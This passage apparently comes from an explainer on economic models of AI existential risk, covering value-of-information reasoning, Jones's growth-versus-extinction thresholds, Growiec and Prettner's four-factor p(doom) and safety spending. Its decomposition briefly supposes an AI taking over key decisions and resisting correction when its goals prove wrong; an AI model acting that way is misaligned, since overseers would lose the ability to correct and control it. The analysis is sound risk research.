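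If the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, you can ask how much a better estimate would be worth. Suppose a pause in AI development costs $1 trillion and eliminates the risk of a disaster that would cost $20 trillion. Pausing is then worthwhile if the risk is above 5%. A government thinks a thorough study would put the risk at either 1% or 11%, with equal probability. For now its estimate is the average, 6%, so it should pause.

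If the government commissions the study first, half the time it will learn that the risk is 1%, skip the pause and accept an expected loss of $0.2 trillion. The other half of the time it will pause and pay $1 trillion. The average cost is $0.6 trillion, so the study is worth up to $0.4 trillion. If the two possible results had been 6% and 16%, the government would have paused in either case and the study would have been worth nothing.

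Englander recommends breaking p(doom) into parts, as Carlsmith did, only if more analysis is worthwhile. Economists can then answer the economic questions and AI researchers the technical ones. His own project had published a 147-page analysis of this kind, which was still incomplete. He thought choosing the thresholds was much harder than describing how to use them.

### Jones on growth against extinction

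Economists have tried to calculate one such threshold, the risk of extinction worth accepting in return for much faster economic growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, described two models in a lecture summarized by Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, and published the work in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

In the simpler model, AI makes consumption grow 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. An imaginary planner who wants the best for everyone chooses how many years to use AI before switching it off for good and keeping the gains. Jones assumes a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

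One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. The gain and the risk balance when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 1% of ten years' consumption is 10% of one year's. That ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The planner should therefore continue until the ratio reaches ten.

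The ratio rises faster when risk aversion, θ, is higher. With θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, while with θ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If θ = 1, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the total chance of extinction is 33%. If θ = 2, it reaches ten after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total chance of extinction is 4%.

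The annual risk is the same in both cases. Repeating the calculation with other values of life changes the answer again:

| A year of life is worth | Total risk accepted, θ = 1 | Total risk accepted, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' consumption | 50% | 10% |
| 6 years' consumption | 33% | 4% |
| 9 years' consumption | 10% | 1% |

Two people who agree completely about the danger could therefore accept total risks of 50% and 1%.

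Jones also considers what happens if AI cures diseases. The planner is then risking lives to lengthen lives, and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. Suppose AI would double everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80. Someone who counted only people alive today, and valued later years as much as earlier ones, would accept a risk of up to 50%. Counting future generations lowers that limit, because they would lose their whole lives if the gamble failed.

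Such models are also easy to get wrong. Tom Houlden extended Jones's work in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post for non-economists that weakens the case for accepting high risks. In August 2025 he added a note saying that an error in his code had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

### Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use p(doom) more directly in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they first posted in 2025 and published in the journal *Economic Modelling* in 2026. They split the number into four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous stage has happened:

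- p1: somebody builds transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p2: that AI takes over the most important decisions, by force or because people hand them over.
- p3: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p4: its goals are good at first, but it resists correction when they later turn out to be wrong.

Doom can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong later, so

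p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

Growiec and Prettner made up values that roughly reproduce well-known public estimates. The values are not the views of the people who gave those estimates. The last column below shows the chance, multiplied out from these values, of what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, in which AI takes over, has good goals and stays correctable.

| Scenario, with the person or group it matches | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p(doom) | Cornucopia |
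|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Yudkowsky) | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 0% |
| Chances Are Slim (Hendrycks) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | 0.9% |
| 20% for Alignment or Control (Daniel Kokotajlo) | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | 3% |
| Aligned ASI Possible (Hinton) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 15% |
| Machines of Loving Grace (Amodei) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10.5% |
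| Radically Agnostic (Bengio) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| Grok Will Know Better (Musk) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |
| Nothing Ever Changes (superforecasters) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.6% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI (LeCun) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The scenarios for Amodei and Musk differ by only five percentage points on doom, but cornucopia is about six times as likely in Musk's. Anyone deciding whether to build the technology would also want to know the chance of cornucopia, which p(doom) alone doesn't measure.

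Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a planner should accept. In the simplest case, the AI either kills everyone the moment it takes over or makes consumption grow by 30% a year for ever, while without it consumption grows by 1.75%. They discount future wellbeing by 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 45% if θ = 1, 0.28% if θ = 1.5 and 0.001% if θ = 2. They regard 1.5 as realistic, so their main result is that a planner should refuse unless the AI is almost completely safe. (One sentence of the paper gives the limit as 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28%.)

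The 0.28% limit applies to the risk once AI has taken over, so comparing it with an ordinary p(doom) is a mistake. LeCun's p(doom) of 0.01% is below the limit, but in the scenario that matches his figure, the AI has a 1% chance of having bad goals if it takes over, which is well above it. His p(doom) is tiny mainly because a takeover is so unlikely in that scenario.

#### Where the 0.28% comes from

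When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a maximum that no amount of wealth can exceed. With θ = 1.5, that maximum is 2 on the model's scale, where extinction counts as 0 and people today are at about 1.99. Unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing by less than half a percent, so it would not justify even a 1% chance of extinction.

People are so close to the maximum because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence minimum, the level at which living is worth no more than being dead. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the higher figure values a single year of life at $17 million. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential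 Risk?* that American policymakers value an entire life at around $10 million.

If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption for each θ, and everything else stays the same, the limits change as follows:

| θ | Published limit | Value of a year of life it implies | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years' consumption | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 years' consumption | 16% |
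| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 years' consumption | 8% |

A planner with θ = 1.5 should therefore accept a risk more than 50 times as high as the published result suggests. Growiec and Prettner could answer that the survival of humanity is worth more than the price people put on their own lives. That is a reasonable moral position, but it would then account for most of the 0.28%, and realistic risk aversion would account for less. They ask readers to treat the results with caution, because nobody knows whether ordinary attitudes to risk apply to extinction.

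### How much to spend

The case for spending more on safety depends less on these assumptions. In a 2025 paper, Jones multiplies the $10 million value of a life by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the money removed the whole risk, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year for two decades. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

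Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, so there is no need to appeal to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They point out that longtermism can justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't demand.

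Growiec and Prettner arrive at far larger sums. With θ = 1, their planner would permanently give up 87.5% of all consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction at the moment of takeover. Because consumption in that world doubles every 2.3 years, this sacrifice only delays reaching each level of wealth by about seven years. With the probabilities from LeCun's scenario, they find the planner would still give up at least 10%. They cite an estimate that in 2020 the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

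A government also needs to know how much its spending would reduce the risk. Spending $100 billion on research would be a bargain if it lowered the risk from 10% to 5%, but a waste at any p(doom) if it changed nothing. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari praises Jones for tackling the problem despite the lack of data, but warns of "huge uncertainty" about the model's inputs.

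A high p(doom) can weaken the case for some kinds of spending. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), another paper by Growiec and Prettner, claims in its subtitle that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. Discounting is one way this can happen. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in 30 years counts for 41% of its value today. If there is also a 2% chance each year that everyone dies first, it counts for 22%. Someone who announces a high p(doom) to spur people into action may therefore also give them a reason to care less about anything that takes decades to produce benefits, including slow research on making AI safe.
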